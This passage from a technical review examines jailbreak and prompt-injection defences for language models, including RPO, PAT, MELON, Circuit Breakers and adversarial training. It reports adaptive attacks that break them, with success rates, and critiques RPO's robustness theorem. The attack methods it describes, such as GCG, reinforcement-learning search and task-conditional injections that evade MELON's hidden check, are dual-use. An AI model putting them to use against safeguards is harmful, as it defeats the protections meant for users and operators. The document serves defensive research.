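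RPO appears to hold up better. When Zhou and colleagues let the attacker optimise with the defensive text in place, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama-2, both stayed at 0%. They report that 500 steps of GCG could not break the defence, and that many of the answers PAIR obtained began by agreeing but were harmless or irrelevant.

This test has two weaknesses. Without any defence, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-2 and GCG on 2%, so the model was hardly vulnerable to begin with. The adaptive test also omits the role-play prompts, which already worked on 70% of requests to Vicuna. RPO's worst result is therefore far better in the adaptive test than in the static one, simply because the two tests used different attacks.

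Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about attackers that RPO did not meet in training. They measure the benefit of RPO as a difference between two safety scores, where a higher score means safer answers. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{Diff} = \sum_{\hat{x}} \Big[ R_{\text{with RPO}}(\hat{x}, \tau) - R_{\text{without RPO}}(\hat{x}, \zeta) \Big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a harmful request, $\tau$ is the attacker used in training and $\zeta$ is the new attacker. The trouble is that the two scores come from different attackers. Suppose that, for one request, the model with RPO scores 0.9 against the training attacker and the model without it scores 0.5 against the new one, so the difference is 0.4. If the new attacker becomes stronger and the undefended score falls to 0.1, the difference grows to 0.8. But the developer needs to know how the model with RPO scores against the new attacker,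 and that could also have fallen to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues sensibly say in their text that a stronger attacker may weaken RPO, yet the bound they print goes up as the attacker improves. It therefore guarantees nothing against stronger attackers.

### An independent test

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. The designers of most of these defences had claimed attack success rates near zero. The team's affiliations, as listed in the USENIX Security 2026 conference programme, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so they set no tight limit on computation and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one.

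Only RPO and Circuit Breakers, a method that changes a model's weights, are refusal defences. The other ten guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Most of these were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to handle email, calendars and similar tasks.

All the attacks repeat four steps: propose candidate texts, score them, select the best and update how they propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues used three automated versions and one with human attackers.

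The reinforcement-learning attack did the most damage to the refusal defences. An attacking model without safety training wrote a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, and revised the prompt. It made five attempts per session, and only the best counted. Each request had 32 sessions, for a total of at least 160 attempts. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the score combined the probability of the target harmful text with the output of HarmBench's classifier. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

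The gradient attack was ordinary GCG, run only against RPO. The search attack, used on AgentDojo, had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose eight new texts at a time based on earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Kind | Threat | ASR of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Added text | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Added text | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added text | Prompt injection | 95% |
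| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Success in every case |
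| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and the figure for MELON comes from tests with Llama-3.3-70B. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the benchmarks and attacks differ.

Against RPO, reinforcement learning reached a 98% success rate and GCG reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues think the same types of attack succeed on models with and without prompt-based defences. They argue more generally that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, and that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks during training. RPO also does this, though only every 50 steps, so generating attacks during training is evidently not enough by itself.

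### Which comparisons with the original figures are fair?

The 98% is not comparable to the 6% that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4, because the benchmark and the judge are different and the model very probably is too. Nasr and colleagues don't name the model behind their RPO results. It can't have been GPT-4 in the GCG test, since GCG needs gradients and OpenAI does not release GPT-4's weights.

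The closest comparison is between the two GCG results on HarmBench. In the original paper, Zhou and colleagues report that GCG succeeded against RPO on 6.7% of requests to Llama-2 and about 18% of requests to Vicuna-13B. Nasr and colleagues got 96% against RPO with the same algorithm. That is higher than the 65.6% Zhou and colleagues report for Vicuna with no defence, so either the later attack was much stronger or the model was easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues give no undefended result for the model they tested with RPO, so their figures do not show how much RPO hindered the attack, if at all.

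The conflict with Zhou and colleagues' own adaptive test is harder to resolve. Both tests ran GCG with the defensive text in place. The attack had success rates of 0% and 1% on JailbreakBench after 500 steps in one test, and 96% on HarmBench after an unreported number of steps in the other. More computation, better tuning or a weaker model could each account for some of the gap. Someone would have to repeat the attack on a named model, with and without RPO, to find out how much each contributes.

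Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to guide the search, and an attacker that optimises against a classifier can learn to fool it without obtaining anything harmful. They saw something similar with StruQ, where the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times. They say they checked all the attacks by hand for this reason, which makes the classifier's errors less of a concern.

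Despite the missing details, the result is enough to support their claim that a defence cannot count as robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. Two quite different attacks defeated RPO on nearly every request. RPO may still help against people who paste in old jailbreaks, and the static tests suggest that it does on some models.

### Added text against prompt injection

Nasr and colleagues' results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are more detailed and include the undefended baseline that is missing for RPO. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in 100% of scenarios without a defence, 99% with Spotlighting and 95% with Prompt Sandwiching. The defences also barely delayed the attacker, as the median number of queries before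 the first success was 13 without a defence and 14 with either one.

GPT-5 Mini is an exception, with an ASR of 75% without a defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such defences add no robustness. They expect a larger budget, such as several parallel searches, to produce a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini too. That is plausible, given how much their results varied between runs, but they did not test it.

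The two defences mostly left the models as useful as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 75% with Spotlighting. Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate, however, fell from 57% to 39%.

To test the defences against human attackers, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition covered only prompt injection, so it provides no evidence about RPO. Participants faced 40 challenges on AgentDojo and could see the model's reasoning and actions after each attempt. They defeated every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

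Attempts succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it on four of six model configurations. The success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. These percentages pool attempts by experts and beginners and include repeated guesses, so they are weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm, but they don't show a consistent benefit either.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because there were many of them, whereas the search ran only once on each scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

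### Can a developer keep the prefix secret?

In response to adaptive attacks, Mo and colleagues argue that developers should aim for robustness when key parts of the defence are hidden. A company that runs a model controls everything between the user and the weights, so it can add a prefix that no user sees. Mo and colleagues regard robustness against an attacker who knows everything as an ideal that is too demanding in practice. If they are right, the 1.8% from the static test is more relevant than the 24.8% from the adaptive one.

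The reply is somewhat convincing for an attacker who prepares a text on an undefended copy of the model and uses it once. It is less convincing for an attacker who can query the defended model, because a hidden prefix still affects the answers, and the attacker can learn from them which attempts came closer. The reinforcement-learning attack on RPO used such feedback, along with token probabilities, which not every service reveals. Its attacking model had a description of the method, but the attack does not depend on reading the defensive text.

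MELON, a defence against prompt injection, allows a rough test of how much secrecy helps a defence. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tools' output. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, the instruction must have come from that output, and MELON raises an alarm. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

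On Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON. By trial and error, it found texts that triggered the harmful action only in the normal run. Given full details of the paper and the implementation, it succeeded in 95%, because it soon found a way to make the instruction conditional on the task. Secrecy therefore raised the share of scenarios in which the defence held from 5% to 24%, which is a real gain, but the defence still failed in most scenarios.

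The competition's results are more favourable to secrecy. Participants did not know which challenges had a defence, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON cut the share of successful attempts from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still succeeded 69 times across all the models, but they needed many more tries. That delay could be useful to a company that can detect and block users who keep trying. On GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, however, the share of successful attempts was slightly higher with MELON, at 2.4% compared with 1.9%.

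The analogy between MELON and prefixes is loose, because an attacker who knows MELON's hidden procedure can defeat it outright, whereas a prefix makes refusal more likely even if the attacker knows its wording. Mo and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Vicuna, where the prefix lowered the average ASR by about 50 points when the attacker knew it and by a further 22 when the attacker did not. Those attacks were fairly weak, though, and the 22 points probably overstate the value of secrecy alone, because the attacker who knew the prefix could also optimise against the defended model.

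A prefix may also be hard to keep secret. With RPO, the model sometimes mentions the defensive text in its answer. Mo and colleagues present using one prefix on many models as an advantage, but a single leak would then expose all of those models.

### A newer defence without an adaptive test

Obidov and colleagues tested DDPO, which inserts a vector tailored to each prompt, on five open models. On every model, the average ASR was lower with DDPO than with PAT, RPO or DRO. The averages ranged from 0.4% to 1.4% with DDPO, compared with 6.8% to 71.2% without a defence. The highest ASR for any single attack on a model defended by DDPO was 4.4%, for PAIR on OpenChat. With DDPO, the models answered between 93% and 98% of harmless requests that sound alarming, and none lost more than two points on MMLU.

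DDPO did slightly worse in one case. On Llama 3, harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded 2.6% of the time with DDPO and 1.3% without it. The difference is a few prompts and could be due to chance.

Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model's weights, but they report no attack optimised with DDPO in place. Nobody else appears to have published an attack on DDPO so far. The attack success rates of around 1% against DDPO are therefore comparable with PAT's 1.8% on Vicuna, which Mo and colleagues measured before they let the attacker optimise against the prefix.

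## What limits a defence that only adds text to the prompt?

Nasr and colleagues' attacks beat RPO on nearly every request, but they tested only one method of finding defensive text, and a better search might find text that holds up. There are three reasons to think some weakness would remain whatever text the developer chose: added text may only strengthen refusal the model has already learned, it can do less than a change to the weights, and a long enough prompt may outweigh it. The counterargument is Zhou and colleagues' theorem about new attackers, but it has other faults besides the mismatched scores already described.

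### Added text relies on refusal the model already has

If RPO only strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, as Zhou and colleagues believe, it inherits any gaps in that tendency.

One limit is that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that, on harmful requests, they differed mostly in the probabilities of the first few tokens. Forcing a model without safety training to begin its answer with a refusal phrase made it much safer, because it tended to continue the refusal. A model that has begun to comply also tends to continue, which helps the attacker. PAT and RPO both train their text to make a refusal probable from the first token, but neither trains it to stop a harmful answer that has already begun.

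A short text may not have much influence later in the answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that, for any given model, a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss per token if the answer is long enough. But the average can change very little even when the effect at the start is large. If a defensive text adds 10 to the loss of a 1,000-token compliant answer, all of it in the first few tokens, the average rises by only 0.01, yet the answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable. A short text can therefore still prevent harmful answers, but it has to do so at the start, which Zou and colleagues' attack targets.

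Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of what the model computes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that one direction in each model's space of internal vectors largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that several independent directions can control refusal, so the earlier claim of a single direction was too strong.

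If a defensive text works by pushing the model's vectors towards refusal, an attack can push them back. The text may also push harmless questions towards refusal along with harmful ones, as Zheng and colleagues found with hand-written safety prompts. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero. A jailbroken request scores −2, and a harmless request that sounds alarming scores −1. A text that adds 1.5 to every score makes the model refuse the harmless request and still answer the jailbroken one. To avoid this, the text would have to affect the two requests differently, based on whatever still distinguishes them after the attacker has disguised the harmful one.

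Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied how much the harmful request influences the model during an attack. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight every token gives to itself and the tokens before it. The weights for each token add up to one. Hu and colleagues measured the total weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request, and divided it by the total for the same request without an attack. They ran GCG on four open models for 2,000 steps, using 100 AdvBench requests and attack strings of 60 tokens. On Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, the median ratio over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end.

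Any extra text spreads attention more thinly, which could explain the initial 0.8. It doesn't explain the further fall, because the attack string stayed the same length. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with AutoDAN and with prompts full of examples of compliance. For these, they took finished jailbreaks and replaced some or all of the attacker's words with a placeholder. The more of the attacker's text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less weight the harmful request had.

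This is still a correlation. Hu and colleagues changed the attention weights directly, making large weights larger and small ones smaller, and the models became more resistant to jailbreaks. They offer two explanations. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request, so that the model refuses, or on the attacker's text, so that the answer no longer addresses the request. Only the first explanation supports the idea that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request.

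Results are mixed on whether added text only strengthens existing refusal. If so, it should help least on models with little safety training. Obidov and colleagues found that PAT and RPO made almost no difference on OpenChat, which fits this prediction. But in Mo and colleagues' own tests, PAT had its largest effect on Vicuna, another model with little safety training. Vicuna may have had more capacity to refuse than its behaviour under attack suggested, or optimised text may do more than strengthen existing refusal. A direct test would measure refusal directions and attention with and without the defensive text. Hu and colleagues measured attention under two existing defences and found that it recovered as the attacks failed, but both defences alter the user's message and add no text.

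### Why changed weights can do more than added text

Jailbreaks may draw attention weight away from the harmful request. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that a defensive prefix cannot restore that weight within a single attention layer. The result covers prefix-tuning, in which the developer inserts trained vectors at every layer of the model. Prefix-tuning is more powerful than a soft prompt, which is more powerful than real tokens, so the limit applies to all three.

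Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ of the user's message when there is no prefix. Now add a prefix of one vector $s$, to which token $i$ gives a weight of $A'_{i0}$. The new weight on token $j$ is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

The prefix reduces every weight on the message by the same proportion. Suppose the last token gives a weight of 0.1 to the harmful request and 0.5 to the attack string. If a prefix takes 0.4 of the total weight, those weights fall to 0.06 and 0.30, and the attack string still has five times as much weight as the request.

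The output of an attention head is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. If $t_i$ is the output at position $i$ without the prefix, the output with it is

$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\,W_V s + (1 - A'_{i0})\,t_i$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix of the model's weights. The prefix always adds a vector in the same direction, $W_V s$, and the user's message affects only how much of it the model adds. A longer prefix can combine several directions. In Petrov and colleagues' tests, though, the combination stayed nearly constant from one input to the next. They suspect that each prefix vector has two conflicting jobs, since it has to attract attention and also set the direction of the change.

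An experiment with a small model that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order illustrates the limit. Training all the model's weights taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning failed because the model kept giving most attention to the small numbers first.

A developer who can add only real tokens has even fewer options. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ possible rules that assign a one-token answer to every one-token message, but a single defensive token can select at most $V$ of them. Petrov and colleagues show that one freely chosen vector can select any of these rules, but only in a model they built for the purpose.

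The position of the text also matters. A language model processes text from left to right, so the vectors for PAT's prefix are the same whatever the user types afterwards. RPO's text comes after the user's message, so from the second layer onwards its vectors can depend on that message. Petrov and colleagues note that their result does not extend to soft prompts placed after the input, and by the same reasoning it shouldn't extend to RPO's text. Their result is therefore a weaker argument against RPO than against PAT, but Nasr and colleagues still broke RPO.

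The result is also weaker for a full model than for a single layer. A prefix changes the output of the first layer, so the second layer computes its attention weights from different vectors and can produce a different attention pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large models with many layers. Petrov and colleagues had already softened their conclusion by then. Their first version called prefix-tuning "strictly" less expressive than training all the model's weights, and they changed the word to "potentially" in the April 2024 revision.

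Some results point in the opposite direction. Petrov et al. (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* contains a proof that, for some model of finite size, a suitable prompt exists for every computable function. However, a proof that some model has this flexibility doesn't show that the model a developer has to defend, such as Llama-2, has it.

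In practice, pretraining seems to leave a prefix less room to change a model's behaviour. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model pretrained to predict flips of coins whose biases are uniformly distributed. No prefix, even a soft one, can make its predictions optimal when the coin has one of only two possible biases. Earlier flips can lead the model to predict as if the coin has roughly one particular bias, but not as if it has one of two quite different biases. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) similarly describes two training examples that share a token and that no soft prompt can make a one-layer model reproduce.

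These limits concern tasks that are new to the model, but a safety-trained model has already been trained to refuse. Defensive text only has to trigger refusal in more cases, and none of these proofs rules that out. A more expressive defence isn't necessarily more robust, either. Circuit Breakers changes the model's weights, yet Nasr and colleagues broke it on every request. The argument gives a reason to expect more from training than from added text, but it doesn't explain why RPO failed.

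Wang and colleagues propose a different limit, which is that the prefix and the user's message share attention weight that adds up to one. If every token had equal weight, a 20-token prefix would have 10% of the total next to a 180-token message and 1% next to a 1,980-token message. A trained prefix can get more than an equal share, but this limit still matters more for jailbreaks because the attacker can exploit it by writing a longer message. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding RPO's text only to longer queries, where its share is likely to be smallest.

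A much longer defensive text has the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues prove that, if a prompt is long enough compared with the query and the answer, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability for all queries that have the same length and the same last token. A defence that long would refuse everything or nothing. They recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly proportional to the answer's. Their theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem for a real model, but it is consistent with Mo and colleagues' finding that too long a prefix can make a model less useful.

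### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

In Wolf and colleagues' model of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, a defensive prefix can only lower the odds from which the attacker starts. Let $F$ be the factor by which the prefix divides the ill-behaved component's odds, and $r$ the factor by which each of the attacker's sentences multiplies them. If the component's initial weight is $\alpha$, the odds after $k$ sentences are, in simplified form,

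$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{r^k}{F}$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $r$ is 10, as before, a prefix that divides the odds by 10,000 raises the number of sentences needed for even odds from six to ten.

Wolf and colleagues' argument requires more than a "non-zero probability" of harmful behaviour, since every token has a probability above zero. It requires a component of the model that keeps behaving badly once the prompt has made it dominant. A model without such a component might still produce a harmful sentence by accident once in a billion answers, but the attacker's sentences would have nothing to strengthen.

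The argument also assumes that the model treats the attacker's words as evidence of what comes next. In ordinary text, a page of abuse makes more abuse likely. Safety training might teach a model to treat the user's words differently from its own, so that a hostile message makes a refusal more likely. Then $r$ would be below 1 for such messages, and the attacker would need another kind of text. It is hard to say how far real models satisfy this assumption, but jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance suggest that they do to some extent.

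The attack also depends on how much text the attacker can send. Suppose a service accepts messages of up to 4,000 tokens, or about 200 sentences of 20 tokens. If $r$ is 10, the limit makes no difference, because the attacker needs only six sentences to reach even odds without a prefix and ten with a prefix that divides the odds by 10,000. If $r$ is only 1.05, the attacker needs 284 sentences without the prefix and 472 with it, and both exceed the limit. At 200 sentences, the probability of the ill-behaved component is about 1.7% without the prefix and about two in a million with it. The theorem therefore may not apply when message length is limited, and in this example the prefix and the limit work well together.

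However, 1.7% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A 4,000-token limit would also shut out users with long documents, while a 100,000-token limit would let the attacker write 5,000 sentences and overwhelm even this prefix. More importantly, known attacks can be short. A single 20-token GCG string was enough to jailbreak Llama-2 on most requests. Such strings may not work by accumulating evidence, so a length limit that defeats Wolf and colleagues' attacker could still leave the model open to GCG.

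The attacker also has to find a prompt that works. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of limited length makes a given answer probable enough is NP-complete, even for a single request. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently. This result does not guarantee the developer protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and GCG often succeeds in practice. It also applies to the developer, who has to search the same kind of space for a defensive text.

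### Does RPO's guarantee hold?

Zhou and colleagues describe optimising for RPO's objective as "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". For a known attacker and the training requests, a developer who can choose the best possible text, including no text at all, cannot end up worse off. But RPO's search isn't certain to find the best text, so even this guarantee holds only for an ideal version of the method.

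For new requests and a new attacker, they print this bound, which holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{Diff}_{\text{new}} \;\geq\; \text{Diff}_{\text{train}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + n\,p$$

Here $n$ is the number of training requests, $p$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the training attacker on a given request, and $\text{Diff}_{\text{train}}$ is the benefit of RPO against the training attacker. $\text{Diff}_{\text{new}}$ is the difference defined earlier, which mixes scores from the two attackers. The plus sign in front of $n\,p$ makes the bound rise as the new attacker gets stronger.

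The plus sign is not a misprint, as their proof shows. (The calculations from here on are not in their paper.) For one request, let $a$ be the safety score with RPO against the training attacker, and let $b_\tau$ and $b_\zeta$ be the scores without RPO against the training attacker and the new one. Then

$$a - b_\zeta = (a - b_\tau) + (b_\tau - b_\zeta)$$

The last bracket is positive when the new attacker is stronger. Changing the plus to a minus would match the paper's warning that a stronger attacker may weaken RPO, but it would not match the paper's definition.

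The next step of the proof is itself invalid. Zhou and colleagues replace the last bracket with $1/n$ wherever the new attacker is stronger and with zero everywhere else, and both replacements can make the claimed lower bound too high. With 25 requests, $1/n$ is 0.04. If the new attacker lowers the score by only 0.01 on one request and matches the old attacker on the rest, they credit RPO with a gain of 0.04 instead of 0.01. If the new attacker is weaker on a request, the bracket is negative, but they count it as zero.

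The final formula can also give impossible values. $\text{Diff}_{\text{new}}$ is an average difference between scores that lie between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1. With 25 requests and a new attacker that is stronger on half of them, $n\,p$ is 12.5. Even if RPO had no benefit in training, the printed bound would exceed 1 once the new attacker was stronger on more than about 5% of requests.

A more useful bound would score the defended model against the new attacker. Let $q$ be the probability that the new attacker gets a lower safety score from the defended model than the training attacker does. The loss on any one request is at most 1, so

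$$\text{average safety against the new attacker} \;\geq\; \text{average safety against the training attacker} - q$$

If the defended model scores 0.95 against the training attacker and $q$ is 0.3, its score against the new attacker is at least 0.65. This bound falls as the attacker improves. But nobody can measure $q$ for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the bound gives no guarantee in advance. A certified defence does give one, because it comes with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind.

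### How far 25 training requests can go

The square-root term in RPO's bound has a separate problem. It allows for the chance that the training requests were unusually easy, and for 25 requests and 95% confidence it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 25}} \approx 0.24$$

This is correct if the developer chose the text before seeing the 25 requests. RPO searches for text that works well on those same requests, so part of its apparent success may be luck.

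A standard correction, the union bound, allows for the possibility that any of the candidate texts looks better than it is. RPO's text has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are $32{,}000^{20}$ candidates and the term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \ln 32{,}000 + \ln 20}{2 \times 25}} \approx 2.05$$

The benefit can't exceed 1, so a margin of error of 2.05 is too large to be informative. The developer would need about 10,500 training requests to reduce it to 0.1.

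The union bound is pessimistic, since a run of RPO tests only 32,000 texts (64 at each of 500 steps). Even if the developer had listed those texts in advance, the margin would still be large, at 0.52. They can't, because the candidates at each step depend on how earlier candidates performed on the training requests.

Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for prompts in general. They prove that the number of training examples must grow in proportion to the prompt's length to guarantee that good results carry over to new examples for every possible model. With 25 examples and a vocabulary of 32,000, their theorem implies that for some model and some set of requests, there is a 99% probability that a 20-token prompt exists whose success rate on the examples differs from its true success rate by at least 99 percentage points. This means that 25 requests can't provide a guarantee without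 further assumptions about the model. They constructed that model for the proof, so the result doesn't mean that RPO's text does this badly on Llama-2.

The developer can fix this fairly easily by testing the finished text on requests that played no part in the search. The simple formula then applies again, and about 150 requests are enough for a margin of 0.1. The 100 requests in JailbreakBench give a margin of about 0.12, provided they don't overlap with the training requests. Both margins apply only to requests drawn from the same source as the test set, and only to the attacks that the developer ran.

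## How does adversarial training of a language model work?

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so the developer can adjust far more values than the 20 tokens of a defensive prefix. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after tiny changes to a picture's pixels.

### The min-max formula

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from a formula that they credit to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers:

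$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y$ is the correct answer, such as the label "cat". The pairs come from a training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The model is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For a picture, $T(x)$ might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a few percent.

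The inner loop, shown in brackets, searches for the allowed change that increases the current model's loss the most. The developer then looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. The model trains only against attacks in $T(x)$, so the choice of that set is important, and most versions of adversarial training for language models differ in how they make it.

For a language model, $T(x)$ might contain every 20-token string that an attacker could append to a request. No program can search them all, so the "max" in the formula becomes the best attack found with a limited amount of computation.

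Someone who jailbreaks a language model wants a particular kind of answer, whereas someone who attacks a classifier may accept any wrong label. The inner loop therefore uses Zou and colleagues' objective to find the input $\hat{x}$ that makes a compliant opening, $y_{\text{comply}}$, most probable. The training loss also includes the probability of a refusal, so the search may miss attacks that only weaken the refusal, as in PAT. Xhonneux and colleagues mention searching instead for inputs that make the refusal less probable, but they leave this to future work.

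### One training step

A typical step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of harmful requests and searches for an attack on each, using the model's current weights.
2. With the attacks in place, it computes how probable a refusal and a compliant opening are. One part of the loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable (the "toward" loss), and another falls as the compliant opening becomes less probable (the "away" loss).
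3. It takes some harmless requests with good answers, leaves them unattacked, and computes the ordinary training loss on them.
4. It adds up the losses and changes the weights slightly to reduce the total. The next search for attacks then runs on the changed model.

Mazeika and colleagues use this total, where $b$ is a harmless request and $y_{\text{help}}$ a good answer to it:

$$-\log p(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p(y_{\text{comply}} \mid \hat{x})\big) \;-\; \log p(y_{\text{help}} \mid b)$$

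Suppose that under attack the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the refusal and 0.5 to the compliant opening. The toward loss is then 1.20 and the away loss 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the losses fall to 0.22 and 0.11. The third term discourages the model from refusing everything, as the harmless questions do in PAT.

### Fresh attacks and fixed ones

Developers can use less compute by collecting attacks once, before training starts, and training on that collection. But an attack string optimised against the original weights may stop working after a few updates. Further training on it then achieves little, although other strings that nobody has looked for may still work.

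Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested how much this matters by using their method to train models both ways. The at-least-one ASR was 25% on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and 52.5% on Llama 3 when attacks were generated only on the original model. It fell to 12.5% and 25% when attacks were generated during training. They tested only 40 requests, so the difference on Zephyr is five requests, or four if the Zephyr figure is 15%, as in their main table. The difference on Llama 3 is 11 requests, which is harder to attribute to chance.

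Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma, a small Google model, on the same harmful requests and refusals but without the inner loop that generates attacks. The model became no more robust, so the benefit of their method comes from the attacks, not from extra training on refusals.

Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, changes the weights without an inner loop. Andy Zou and colleagues published it in 2024. During training on harmful text, the developer penalises similarity between the internal vectors of the trained model and those of the original, until the two point in unrelated directions. On ordinary text, the developer penalises any distance between the two models' vectors. The trained model should then stop producing coherent text when it starts to write something harmful, whatever the prompt.

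An advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's wording. But it relies on harmful answers always passing through internal states like those in the training text. The training doesn't cover an attacker who can search for prompts that reach a harmful answer through other states.

### Searching over real tokens

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), uses GCG in the inner loop, but GCG is slow. They estimate that optimising one GCG string against a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their training run needed 4,000 attacks (eight at each of 500 updates), and optimising each one from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

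The program keeps a pool of 180 attack strings throughout training, so it rarely has to start a search from scratch. At each update, it picks eight strings from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Since the weights change only slightly between updates, a string that nearly worked before is a good starting point for the next search. After every 50 updates, the program replaces a random 20% of the pool with new starting strings to keep the attacks varied.

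The attacks are weak by a real attacker's standards. A string that stays in the pool for all 500 updates gets about 111 steps of GCG on average, compared with 500 in Zou and colleagues' runs, and only about 13% of the original strings last that long. However, each of R2D2's strings is tailored to a single request, whereas PAT's have to work for all requests.

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training, and used the same refusal text for every harmful request. The harmless data came from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations.

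### Searching over vectors

Continuous attacks avoid the search over tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker shift the vector of each token in the harmful request by a small amount, with no need for the result to match any real token:

$$T(x) = \big\{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \leq \epsilon \text{ for every token } i\big\}$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's token vectors. The program starts from some shift and improves it ten times, each time by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that the gradient indicates:

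$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p(y_{\text{comply}} \mid x + \delta)\big)$$

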